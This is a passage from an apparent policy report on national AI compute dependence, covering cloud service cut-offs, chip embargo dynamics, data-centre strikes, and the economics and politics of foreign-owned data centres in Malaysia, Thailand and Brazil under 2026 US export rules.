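American companies have also cut off individual foreign customers from ordinary cloud services. Three cases from 2025 involve Microsoft. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court. In July, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, Microsoft suspended services to the refiner. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara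 sued in Delhi. In September, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, following press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

The Nayara case shows that a country can have good relations with Washington and still lose an American service, because the company also has to consider European law. In the Israeli case, no government ordered the suspension; Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service. A guarantee from the US government wouldn't have helped either customer. Nayara got its services back quickly after going to court in its own country, where Microsoft has a large business to protect. A small state without such a market would have less influence over the company.

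These suspensions are good evidence that a provider can cut off a customer. None of them affected a whole country or a large AI cluster, so they are weak evidence that a provider would cut off an entire friendly state.

### Software support and spare parts

A country that owns its chips still needs outside help to keep them running. Engineers have to install security fixes and new drivers (the programs that let other software use a chip) and replace failed memory, power supplies and network cables. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022 and closed its office there that October. Russian owners kept their chips but had to look elsewhere for parts and expert help. Little is publicly known about how well their clusters have worked since.

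US law could also stop maintenance in a country under no embargo. The ban on servicing Huawei's Ascend chips extends to any item exported in violation of US rules. BIS now argues that some data centres built for Chinese tenants needed a licence from the start. If BIS is right, a manufacturer that knows about such a violation would take a legal risk by repairing the servers, even if the data centre later changed hands.

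This kind of interruption causes harm gradually. Software that is already installed usually keeps working, but unpatched security flaws accumulate, and new models may not run on old drivers. An owner can prepare by storing spare parts. For the cluster of 10,000 H100-class GPUs described earlier, which costs about €300 million, a stock of 500 spare chips would cost €15 million. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, that stock would last six months. Keeping the cluster at full size for three years would take about 3,000 spares, which would cost €90 million and have to be bought before the supplier withdrew.

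### Strikes on data centres

In March 2026 Iranian strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE and, according to EnterpriseAM, damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones there. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, and cloud companies advise customers to use several so that one failure doesn't stop their work. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to resources and data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. For those customers the interruption had by then lasted six months, and it may be permanent.

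Iran also struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. Its Revolutionary Guard said the site had "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". Whether or not the claim is true, Amazon's American nationality seems to have helped make the site a target. American operators are also exempt from the new licence requirement in Malaysia and the four other countries. A host country near a conflict may therefore improve its chip supply by choosing an American operator, but also increase its physical risk.

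Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5–20 million per data centre site and stop intruders and vehicles, but not missiles. More advanced security can add up to 5% to construction costs. Keeping copies in another country protects data much better. Jesse Marks, head of the advisory firm Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can move work from a damaged site to one of its data centres abroad, while a state that runs its own infrastructure often has nowhere to move it.

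National ownership therefore does not protect against this danger and may make it worse, particularly if the government has put all its chips in one building. The government would also have to order replacements, and possibly apply for new licences, when other buyers are already waiting.

### How quickly a chip embargo would take effect

Suppose a country has kept pace with the rest of the world and the United States then stops all deliveries to it. Each year the country loses a share *d* of its chips to breakdowns, while the world's compute grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years, the country's position relative to the world, compared with where it started, is:

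relative position = ((1 − d) ÷ g)^t

With breakdowns of 10% a year and growth of 2.5 times a year, the country falls to 0.9 ÷ 2.5, or 36% of its starting position, after one year and to 13% after two. Both inputs are illustrative, although the growth factor matches Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for quarterly sales of compute. The second row of the table uses Emberson's higher estimate for the world's total.

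| Yearly breakdowns | World growth per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 times | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 3.3 times | 27% | 7% | 2% |
| None | 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Most of the decline comes from growth elsewhere. A country whose chips never broke would still drop to 40% in the first year, so a large store of spare parts would do little for its standing in AI. Spare parts matter much more for keeping public services running. If 10% of working chips fail each year, 73% still work after three years. At 25% a year, which is possible if the manufacturer also withdraws support, 42% do.

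The table overstates the harm to most countries, because few of them are keeping pace. A country whose compute grows 50% a year would slip to 60% after one year and 36% after two, even with open access to chips. The harm from the embargo in the second year is therefore the difference between 36% and 13%.

Old chips also become more useful as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, after two years one chip could do the training work that eight did before. The 81% of chips that remained by then could train a model that would once have needed six and a half times as many chips as the original cluster had. This assumes that researchers keep publishing their methods and that the country has engineers who can use them. The country would still be far behind the leaders, who would have the same methods and many more chips.

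Chips that run finished models become outdated more slowly than chips used for training. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while their 16-bit arithmetic performance doubles in less than half that time. If those rates continue, a chip released three years into an embargo would do arithmetic more than four times as fast as one released at the start, but read its memory less than twice as fast. Since memory speed often limits text generation, a government chatbot would fall behind much less than a training programme.

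Losing rented services would hurt a country much faster than a chip embargo. A country that rents four-fifths of its compute abroad and owns the rest would fall to 20% of its former capacity within hours if its providers stopped serving it. At the rates in the first row, a chip embargo would take about 19 months to reduce a country that owned all its compute to 20% of its former relative position.

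A country that rents can recover sooner once the interruption ends, because its provider can restore access almost at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A country coming out of a chip embargo has to rejoin the manufacturers' queue, where large customers have booked capacity years ahead. A short dispute therefore does more harm to a country that rents, while a long one may do lasting damage to a country that planned to build.

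### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why a state might use such power. Global networks tend to concentrate their traffic on a few hubs because everyone benefits from using the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with institutions able to use that authority, can exploit everyone else's dependence on it. The state can deny an opponent access (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). The article's examples are financial messaging and internet infrastructure. In 2012, for instance, the messaging service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for them to send or receive international payments.

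Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where a few firms in one or two countries control access to the technology. American chip controls have both effects. BIS can refuse deliveries, and it collects information from exporters' monthly reports and from the customer checks it expects of data centres. Friendly countries may experience monitoring more often than refusals, since monitoring continues even while chips keep arriving.

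Woodward and Rogoyski see the June directive as a chokepoint closing. That accurately describes what happened to customers, but nothing public suggests that the United States wanted a concession from any foreign government. It acted against an American company over a security concern and cut off Americans too. The episode therefore shows that the US government can withdraw a service quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the government would do so to pressure another state.

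The Emirati licences of 2025 fit the theory better, if the reports about Lutnick are accurate. For several months the US government withheld chips that the UAE needed, then released them after receiving investment plans. The threat to future deliveries was enough, without any threat to the chips already in the country, because the UAE had just announced an enormous campus. A country content with the chips it has would be harder to pressure this way.

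A chip embargo takes effect more slowly than a payments cut-off. A bank that loses its messaging service can't complete its next transfer, but a data centre that loses its supplier can keep serving users with the chips it has, probably into next year. This delay gives both governments time to negotiate. It may also make an embargo more tempting, because the effects look mild at first.

### What a cut-off costs the supplier

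A supplier that cuts off its customers also loses sales and trust. CEPA argues that European and Asian customers now look for "less erratic sources" of AI and that the ban's damage to the United States' reputation will be hard to repair, because the country has to persuade them that it is reliable. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar argument and expects countries that avoid American AI to turn mostly to China. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned publicly that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

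American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to oppose restrictions. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government issued the June directive despite those commercial interests. Lost sales may have helped keep the outage short, although there is no direct evidence of that.

The argument is stronger for models than for chips. A company that distrusts American models can download a Chinese open-weight one the same day, but a government that distrusts Nvidia can't get comparable Chinese chips in large numbers. During the present shortage, Nvidia can also redirect to other customers any supply that Washington stops it from selling to a particular country, as it did with the capacity it had reserved for H200 sales to China. The deterrent should strengthen if chips become plentiful or Huawei begins to export in volume.

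Repeated restrictions also push customers to build replacements. During the 1990s the United States limited exports of strong encryption, but researchers published the methods and programmers spread free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up the limits. Open-weight models can spread in the same way, but chips can't, because copying one requires a factory. GPS is a closer comparison for hardware, since Russia, China and Europe all built alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. But those systems took many years to build, and politicians considering a cut-off may not give much weight to customers who would be lost after they leave office.

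Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It cites more efficient methods, gaps in enforcement and a grey market growing faster than the authorities' ability to contain it. This is a reasonable argument against relying on controls to hold back China, but it is less reassuring for a law-abiding importer. A health ministry, for example, can't plan a national data centre around smuggled chips that have no warranty.

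### Judging the likelihood

These cases suggest that some interruptions deserve more concern than others. A country that needs licences should expect at least one delay of several months during a five-year programme. Any country that uses American services could suddenly lose one, though probably not all of them at once. A complete and lasting chip embargo against a friendly country looks unlikely, but the Gulf's experience before 2025 is a reason not to dismiss it. The risk of physical attack depends almost entirely on location.

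However, the number of past cut-offs is a poor measure of American power, because a threat can succeed without being carried out. If a government drops a Chinese supplier or promises an investment before Washington refuses a licence, there is no cut-off to count. The UAE made both concessions. American pressure may have caused them, or the UAE may have wanted closer ties anyway and asked for chips in return. Cut-offs would be rare whether the United States was unwilling to use its power or used it so effectively that countries gave way in advance.

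Better licensing data would answer part of the question. For each country, BIS could publish when applications were filed and decided, and how many chips were requested and approved. If Malaysian applicants usually waited two months, a consignment's share of world compute would fall by about 14%, which most governments could tolerate, but a year's wait would reduce it by 60%. Cloud companies could also publish how many customers they suspend and why, as many already do with government requests for data.

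Threats are harder to study because negotiators seldom publish them. The most useful evidence would come from a country that refused an American request, for example by buying Huawei chips for a public project, while its companies still needed American chips. If BIS then took much longer to process those companies' license applications than applications from a similar country that had complied, the delay would be evidence of a threat.

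## What a host country gains from foreign-owned data centres

A foreign-owned data centre brings its host country construction work, rent, electricity sales and a legal claim over what happens on the site. It creates few permanent jobs, and local users get no automatic right to its chips. Much of the evidence comes from Malaysia, which has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. In November 2026 Malaysian companies began to need a licence to import controlled chips, while American companies operating there still did not.

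### Who has authority over the site

If Microsoft runs a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, both Malaysia and the United States can claim authority over it. Under international law, Malaysia can invoke the territorial principle because the data centre is in Malaysia, and the United States can invoke the nationality principle because Microsoft is an American company.

The two claims usually don't conflict. But suppose Washington ordered Microsoft to stop serving a Malaysian company and a Malaysian court ordered it to continue. Microsoft would have to break one country's law, and it would probably obey the government that could hurt it more. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle such conflicts through diplomacy, as they have with the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to data that American companies store abroad.

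Malaysia's experience suggests that territorial authority gives a host country little power when it needs the other state's goods. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the Malaysian trade ministry said that Malaysian law did not control AI servers and that data centres were free to decide whom to lease to. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators who weren't prepared to comply with US rules not to operate in Malaysia. The American pressure came from control over future chip deliveries, so it also worked on purely Malaysian operators.

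### The study of 775 projects

The reach of the nationality principle depends on who operates the world's data centres. To find out, Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for "sovereign compute" projects in 2024 and found them in 123. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any, then collected details from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand. The projects, which include plans as well as working sites, are worth $360 billion in total.

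Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the paper uses reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
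| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but theirs are about four times as valuable on average as everyone else's. Their share of the investment is between 48% and 84%, depending on how many of the projects with no identified operator, which make up 36% of the investment, are American-run. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. By the paper's count, foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, but this includes Chinese companies inside China. Without them the figure is about 49%.

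Investment is a rough measure of capacity. A dollar spent on AI chips buys far more computing than a dollar spent on land or a substation, and some of the announced investment will never happen. Asking about "sovereign compute" probably turned up more government-backed projects than ordinary private ones.

The bigger problem is that the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Emirati campus and most of Malaysia's boom. Malaysia's approvals since 2021 alone are worth more than a quarter of the dataset's total value.

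The paper estimates that the United States could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, counting the 54% located on American soil and 48% of the remaining 46%. In Epoch AI's more recent import data, 72% of new AI compute is in the United States and 18% is outside both the United States and China. If American companies still operate 56% of the AI capacity in those other countries, the total is about 82%. That total uses newer location data but still relies on the 2024 estimate of who operates the capacity.

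Choosing a local operator removes only the claim based on nationality, since every AI project in the sample with known GPUs used American designs.

### What stays in the local economy

AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the value of building a data centre stays in Malaysia, compared with about 70% of the value of running one. AMRO is an official body that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Most of the equipment, from servers to backup generators, is imported, so during construction local companies earn mainly from building work and materials such as cement and steel. Once the site opens, most local income comes from rent, electricity and water.

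An AI site that draws 100 megawatts would hold about 67,000 H100-equivalents, at the 1.5 kilowatts each used earlier for the EU's gigafactories. It would cost €3.3 billion at the EU's estimate of roughly €50,000 per H100-equivalent, which covers the whole facility. If 30% of that went to Malaysia, the country would receive a one-time sum of about €1 billion. The true share is probably lower for an AI site, because chips and servers make up about €2 billion of the total and nearly all of them are imported.

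The benefit is easiest to see in construction. Malaysian builders won a record 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) of data-centre contracts in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). But the country didn't have many idle builders, so some of those working on data centres would otherwise have been building something else. Koen and Ohnuma (2026), in a survey of Malaysia for the OECD, put unemployment at 2.9% in late 2025, the lowest in a decade.

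Data centres create few permanent jobs. AMRO puts the number at 30 to 50 for most of them, plus indirect work for outside repair and maintenance firms. The Malaysian government's forecast is higher. It told parliament in October 2026 that 27 recently approved projects would create 4,053 jobs, an average of 150 each, and that Malaysians would fill 89% of the high-skilled ones, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). Even on that forecast, the investment comes to about 56 million ringgit ($14 million) per job. Lianhe Zaobao's *马国去年至今批准建设27个数据中心* reports that only one of the 27 centres had opened, so most of the jobs had yet to be created.

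The government also requires these projects to have at least 30% local content. If it measures local content as AMRO does, investors already meet this requirement.

Supporters of data centres say that counting jobs misses most of the benefit. According to Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value*, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, who chairs Malaysia's investment agency, argues that the gains are largely indirect and come from developing an AI industry around the sites. Koen and Ohnuma likewise expect local compute to make AI easier for Malaysian companies and start-ups to adopt. This is plausible for work that needs a quick response or uses data that must stay in the country. For most other work, a Malaysian start-up could rent the same service from a data centre in Singapore or Japan.

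Tax revenue is harder to assess because AMRO describes generous incentives but gives no figure for the tax collected. A new operator can choose between a tax allowance worth 60% or 100% of its capital spending and a reduced tax rate of 10% or 15%. Suppose the €3.3 billion site makes a taxable profit of €200 million a year. If the operator could set the 100% allowance against all of that profit, it would pay no income tax for more than 16 years, and it would replace its chips several times in that period. At the 10% rate, it would pay €20 million a year.

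### A share of the computing power

A host can also ask for a contract that reserves some of the chips' capacity for local users. This can address a concern of Zaikariah (2026), at the Malaysian think tank ISIS, who questions how many of Malaysia's data centres serve overseas markets at the expense of long-term domestic interests.

A modest share of a data centre's chips could be worth several times its payroll. For the 100-megawatt site, a 5% share would be about 3,300 H100-equivalents, which would cost about €26 million a year at the earlier estimate of €1.29 per GPU-hour and 70% use. Fifty employees would earn €5 million a year in total even at €100,000 each, which is generous for Malaysia.

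That value assumes the operator provides the time for free. A right to buy it at the market price would be worth much less money, but it could matter a lot in a shortage, when large customers buy whatever capacity is available. Reserving time at an American-run site also helps Malaysia because, under the November rule, the operator can bring in the chips without the licence that a Malaysian company would need.

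### Electricity and water

Data centres used an average of 7% of Malaysia's electricity in 2026 and a record 9.3% in one hot week of August, according to Reuters' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). The energy minister expected their share to reach 31% by 2035, according to a parliamentary reply cited in *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%*. But his ministry later forecast a lower share, 21%, by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*.

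The amounts of power differ less than those percentages do. The earlier forecast works out to an average draw of 8.4 gigawatts in 2035, while 21% of the ministry's forecast for 2050 is about 10.5 gigawatts. The share falls largely because the ministry expects other users to need much more electricity by 2050.

The strain on electricity supply is greatest in Johor. The research firm BMI forecasts that new data centres there will use about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, more than 90% of the net increase in generation it expects across Peninsular Malaysia (Xinhua, *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply*, 2026). The national power company plans to spend 43 billion ringgit on the grid, but major grid projects take five to ten years.

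Electricity sales also overstate what the host gains. At full load and an assumed €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the operator of the 100-megawatt site would pay about €88 million a year for power. Most of that covers the cost of producing it. Malaysia exports natural gas, so burning gas for data centres leaves it less to sell abroad, and war in the Middle East made that gas more valuable in 2026. The country gains only what the operator pays above the full cost of supply, which includes lost exports and new power lines.

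Water is mainly a local problem. AMRO estimates that each 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needs 4.2 million litres a day, as much as 10,000 people use. Measured use seems lower. *The Hidden Costs of Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, a blog post (Hunter, 2026), gives 28.68 million litres a day for sites drawing 1,102 megawatts, or 2.6 million per 100 megawatts. At the use per person implied by AMRO's estimate, that total would supply about 68,000 people in a country of 35 million. The demand matters far more in Johor, where most of the new capacity is and where reservoirs can take eight years to build.

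CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* reports that Johor has stopped approving two less advanced classes of data centre because, the state says, they use up to 50 million litres of water a day. That figure can't be typical, since all of Malaysia's data centres together used little more than half as much. People living beside a Johor construction site also complained to CNA of thick dust, coughing, and higher electricity bills from drying clothes indoors with fans and air-conditioners.

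### Malaysia's boom before November 2026

Johor had almost no data centres in 2020, but by 2024 it had around 80% of Malaysia's operating capacity, helped by cheap electricity and Singapore's ban on large new sites between 2019 and 2022. Approved investment since 2021 reached 385.7 billion ringgit. That total probably leaves out the nearly 28 billion ringgit approved in the third quarter, because although newspapers still used it in November, VietnamPlus' *Malaysia tightens scrutiny of data centres* (2026) had already given it in September.

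Approvals say little about how much computing is actually in place. Published power figures differ by a factor of more than 25, depending on what they count:

| What the figure counts | Power |
|---|---|
| Actual demand in 2025 | 0.85 gigawatts |
| Capacity in operation, October 2026 | 0.93 gigawatts |
| Capacity under construction, October 2026 | 2.0 gigawatts |
| Power agreements signed by June 2026 | 8.4 gigawatts |
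| Pipeline with electricity secured, November 2026 | 12.3 gigawatts |
| Maximum demand of all 117 approved centres | 23.5 gigawatts |

The 2025 figure comes from a report by the credit-rating agency S&P, summarised in The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. The October figures come from BMI. The last row is the trade minister's number. It exceeds the 22.5 gigawatts that the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027, so Malaysia is unlikely to build all of it for many years, if ever.

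Only about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts is linked to American companies, and the other users are "less clear", according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Many are probably Chinese. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. That seems to conflict with the finance minister's statement that western companies dominate Malaysia's large cloud sites. The two claims may cover different places and types of site, and neither comes with published data.

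Some Chinese demand is for chips that export controls don't cover. A source familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, said TikTok had leased less than 40% of the operator's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and used the space for ordinary processors rather than AI. If that is true of other sites, the November rule threatens less of Johor's business than ByteDance's share suggests.

### The shock of November 2026

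The day after the United States announced the rule on 16 November, shares in the Malaysian data-centre builders MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fell nearly 20%, and shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell nearly 10% (Latiff and Kok, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*). These falls reflect more than the rule, because Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating for suspected chip diversion.

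YTL Power's shares fell another 10.4% on 26 November, although the wider Malaysian market rose. The Rakyat Post links the fall to news that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers. This report needs confirmation, because the rule requires a licence rather than a halt, and the article wrongly applies the 90-day deadline for existing services to Malaysian data centres in general.

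Financing has slowed. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution had paused new deals and expected three to six months of uncertainty. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus Grid had recently paused plans to list on the stock market, and another operator, AirTrunk, postponed raising $1.5 billion. The rule was only one cause. S&P had described a $20 billion funding gap in July, and an adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* said some Malaysian deals had stalled before the rule.

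Lenders have good reason to hesitate. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that licensing problems can delay a project, stop it from serving a key customer and reduce the value of its collateral. If a borrower defaulted, for example, a bank might need a US licence to sell the chips to another Malaysian company, which would leave fewer potential buyers.

Sites with American tenants are much safer. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect little harm to the builders they follow, because most of those builders' clients are companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Local operators are more exposed, even when they have no Chinese customers. In Singapore, which became subject to the same requirement, Singtel runs a six-megawatt AI platform that serves only Singapore, mostly its public agencies and researchers. Singtel still expects to need licences, according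 to The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule*.

The damage to the wider economy looks manageable. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, modelled a six-month disruption to data-centre operations and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. It estimated that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The OECD survey forecasts growth of 5.0%, so even this worst case would leave about 4.8%. Data centres and cloud projects made up 35% of all investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, but the small loss in growth suggests that the boom adds less to national income than that share implies.

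### Thailand and Brazil

Thailand resembles Malaysia at an earlier stage. Latiff and Kok report that it had 42 data centres with 3,400 megawatts of computing load and about 750 billion baht ($22.6 billion) of investment as of February 2026. Much of that capacity cannot be operating yet, because the bank DBS estimates that all five newly restricted countries together have about 5,500 megawatts in operation, with roughly 2,500 of that in Singapore and Malaysia.

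Analysts consider Thailand and Malaysia the most exposed of the four Southeast Asian countries because so many of their customers are not American. Thailand drew $9 billion in data-centre investment in the first three quarters of 2025, against Malaysia's $4 billion, according to UN figures cited by CNA, so it may have more unfinished projects to rescue. Thailand also hasn't fully implemented its export-control system, which could count against its buyers when they apply for licences.

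Brazil became subject to the same licence requirement, although most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years went through Southeast Asia. Brazil has more than 200 million people, so a data centre there can support itself from local customers more easily than one in Johor. It also has a large domestic operator, Scala, which was among the companies that appeared most often in the 775-project study. But Scala would need a licence to import controlled chips that Amazon could import without one, so the rule puts the host's own company at a disadvantage against its American rivals.

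### Whether a host gains power after the investor has built

An investor that has not yet built can go elsewhere, so a host attracts it with low taxes and cheap land. Once the investor has sunk money into something it can't move, the host can ask for more. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain, a term Raymond Vernon introduced in 1971. Foreign oil companies, for example, secured exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, but Yew and colleagues recount that by 1973 the producing countries had acquired control and were coordinating their output.

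Malaysia has done much the same with electricity and water. By July 2026 it had raised data centres' electricity costs by an estimated 5–15%, and their water charges had risen 30–50% in the main areas. By September, investors had still submitted more than 40 applications that year to open or expand data centres. AI operators can easily absorb higher power prices. In the earlier cost example, electricity made up €0.15 of the €1.29 cost of an hour of GPU time, so a 15% increase would add about two cents.

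Some of the new penalties look too small to change much. Operators that use less than 85% of their declared power in their first four years must pay RM8.50 per kilowatt a month. If the charge applies to the shortfall below 85%, a site that uses 55 megawatts of a 100-megawatt allocation, in line with the national average in 2025, would pay about 3.1 million ringgit ($750,000) a year. That is tiny compared with a multi-billion-euro investment. A source told The Straits Times that operators reserve extra electricity because the possible profit can outweigh the penalty. In October the trade minister announced a tougher rule under which data centres would pay for contracted electricity even if they didn't use it.

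A host country has the most leverage over a data centre's operator soon after chips are delivered, and that leverage falls until the next delivery. An oil field keeps producing after a government takes it over, but a data centre needs new chips every five years or so, as the old ones wear out or become outdated. In the 100-megawatt example, chips and servers account for about €2 billion of the €3.3 billion. Each time they need replacing, the operator can decide again whether to invest in that country.

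An operator that left would still lose a building, permits and a grid connection, all of which are scarce. But the host can't use the threat of nationalisation as oil producers could. If Malaysia took over an American-run site and gave it to a local company, transferring the chips would require a US licence, and so would buying replacements. The November rule strengthened the American operators' position because fewer other companies can now take their place.

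Hosts also spend their own money, which they may not recover. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reports a warning that some operators' shorter commitments could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and grid connections. A gas plant lasts for decades, so if an operator leaves after five years, the power company has to find another large customer or spread the cost over everyone else's bills.

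The obsolescing bargain therefore seems to hold, within limits, for land, water and electricity, but not for chips. Malaysia can charge Google more for electricity because Google has already built there. It can't use that leverage to get chips for a Malaysian company, because the US government makes that decision. At most, it can hope that American operators will lobby Washington on its behalf, but it's doubtful that they would want to when the licence requirement falls mainly on their competitors.

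### Contract terms and missing figures

A host can protect itself best before construction, while the investor still wants the site. Some terms would deal directly with the weaknesses described above:

| Contract term | What the host gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A reserved share of computing time, with priority in a shortage | Access for local users | The operator loses sales and may want something in return |
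| Payment for contracted electricity until the new power plant has paid for itself | Protection against an early departure | Operators may prefer shorter commitments |
| New chips by an agreed date, or return of the unused power allocation | A site that doesn't tie up scarce electricity with idle space | A refused US licence may make the date impossible |
| Tax relief that ends if jobs or local purchases fall short | Some return for lost revenue | The government needs audited figures |

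Such figures are hard to find. Malaysia's human resources minister, asked in parliament in October how many high-skilled jobs data centres had created, gave no total. In Links' *Malaysia’s data centre boom* (2026), an official of the small opposition party PSM asks the government to publish the tax that operators pay, the subsidies they receive, the technology they transfer and the profits that stay in the country. The party is hostile to the industry, but its list is a sensible one. The yearly gain from a site is roughly:

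net gain = tax paid + extra local income + value of reserved computing − public costs that operators don't cover

"Extra" income is income beyond what the same workers, land and fuel would have earned elsewhere. Counting all of their income would make almost any large construction project look like a success.

Johari told parliament on 1 December that the government does "not even know who is importing these chips," according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia is drafting a law that would make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and imported GPUs. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the GPU requirement will cover only chips subject to US export controls. Even so, the disclosures could give researchers a far better picture of who runs Malaysia's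 AI capacity than the 775-project study does, by letting them count chips instead of dollars.

To determine who benefits from foreign-owned data centres, the Malaysian government would need to know each site's tax payments and tax relief, its number of permanent staff, and the share of its computing time that Malaysian users buy. If local companies and universities used 10% of an American-run site, there would be some support for the claim that data centres help build a national AI industry. If they used less than 1%, Malaysia would mainly be selling land, water and electricity, and should judge the deal by the price it gets for them.

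## Whether American terms can be made to last

Any plan to import American chips for the next five years depends on a forecast of American policy, and such forecasts have proved unreliable. In January 2025 BIS published chip caps that would have covered Malaysia and Poland. The government abandoned them four months later, and in November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia but not on Poland. American officials and experts still disagree about which foreign buyers should get chips, but most want evidence that exported chips stay where they should. Accepting checks may therefore be the most dependable thing a buyer can offer.

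### Export, ration or verify

Supporters of wide exports start from the needs of American companies. CNAS argues that these companies can't get enough data-centre capacity unless the United States exports chips aggressively to allies and democratic partners. Exports also encourage repeat sales, since engineers who learn Nvidia's software and ministries that build services on it will probably buy Nvidia chips again because switching takes time and reduces speed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November 2026 restrictions, it also said that the United States was committed to promoting global adoption of American technology.

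CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes what could happen if the United States exports too little. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped each middle-tier country at about 49,900 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. By CSIS's conversion, that is about 13,200 GB300s, and the cap would have allowed even fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. CSIS rejects some defenders' argument that few of these countries were serious contenders in AI anyway, because telling a country it probably won't win is very different from forbidding it to try. It expected most middle-tier countries to seek a place in the top tier, but warned that some might jointly build a "Third Way", with AI systems a step behind the best and less dependence on Washington.

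The caps never took effect, so this prediction remains untested. Malaysia was considering Huawei chips in September 2026, but this does little to support the prediction, because the US government had dropped the caps long before and BIS had not yet imposed the new licence requirement.

The case for rationing rests on the chip shortage. CNAS argues that while factories can't meet demand, every chip that goes to China is one that an American or allied company doesn't get. This includes older chips such as the H200, which take up manufacturing capacity that could produce newer ones. Congress considered a form of rationing in 2025. The Gain AI Act would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to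 tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

This argument should weaken once the shortage eases. Views on rationing also depend on how quickly people expect AI to advance. CSIS grants that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two or three years might accept alienating partners in exchange for a lead. Huawei can't replace Nvidia in that time, so the United States would lose few sales to rationing at first. Over ten years, the excluded countries would have much more time to find other suppliers.

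CNAS wants the United States to ration chips while still exporting them, favouring democracies over authoritarian states. Current policy doesn't follow that preference. The United Arab Emirates is a monarchy, yet BIS has exempted a list of named Emirati buyers from needing a licence. Brazil is a democracy, but every buyer there needs one unless it has an American parent. A country's access may therefore depend on whether the next administration cares most about democracy, investment in the United States, the operator's nationality or export enforcement.

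Good enforcement has helped buyers under more of these policies than anything else they can offer. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which set caps, would have let an approved company from a middle-tier country hold up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it met strict security requirements and reduced its supply ties with China. The November 2026 rule makes a country's enforcement a factor in licensing, and CNAS wants chips whose location the seller can verify. A trillion-dollar investment pledge, by contrast, has mattered mainly under President Trump.

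### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

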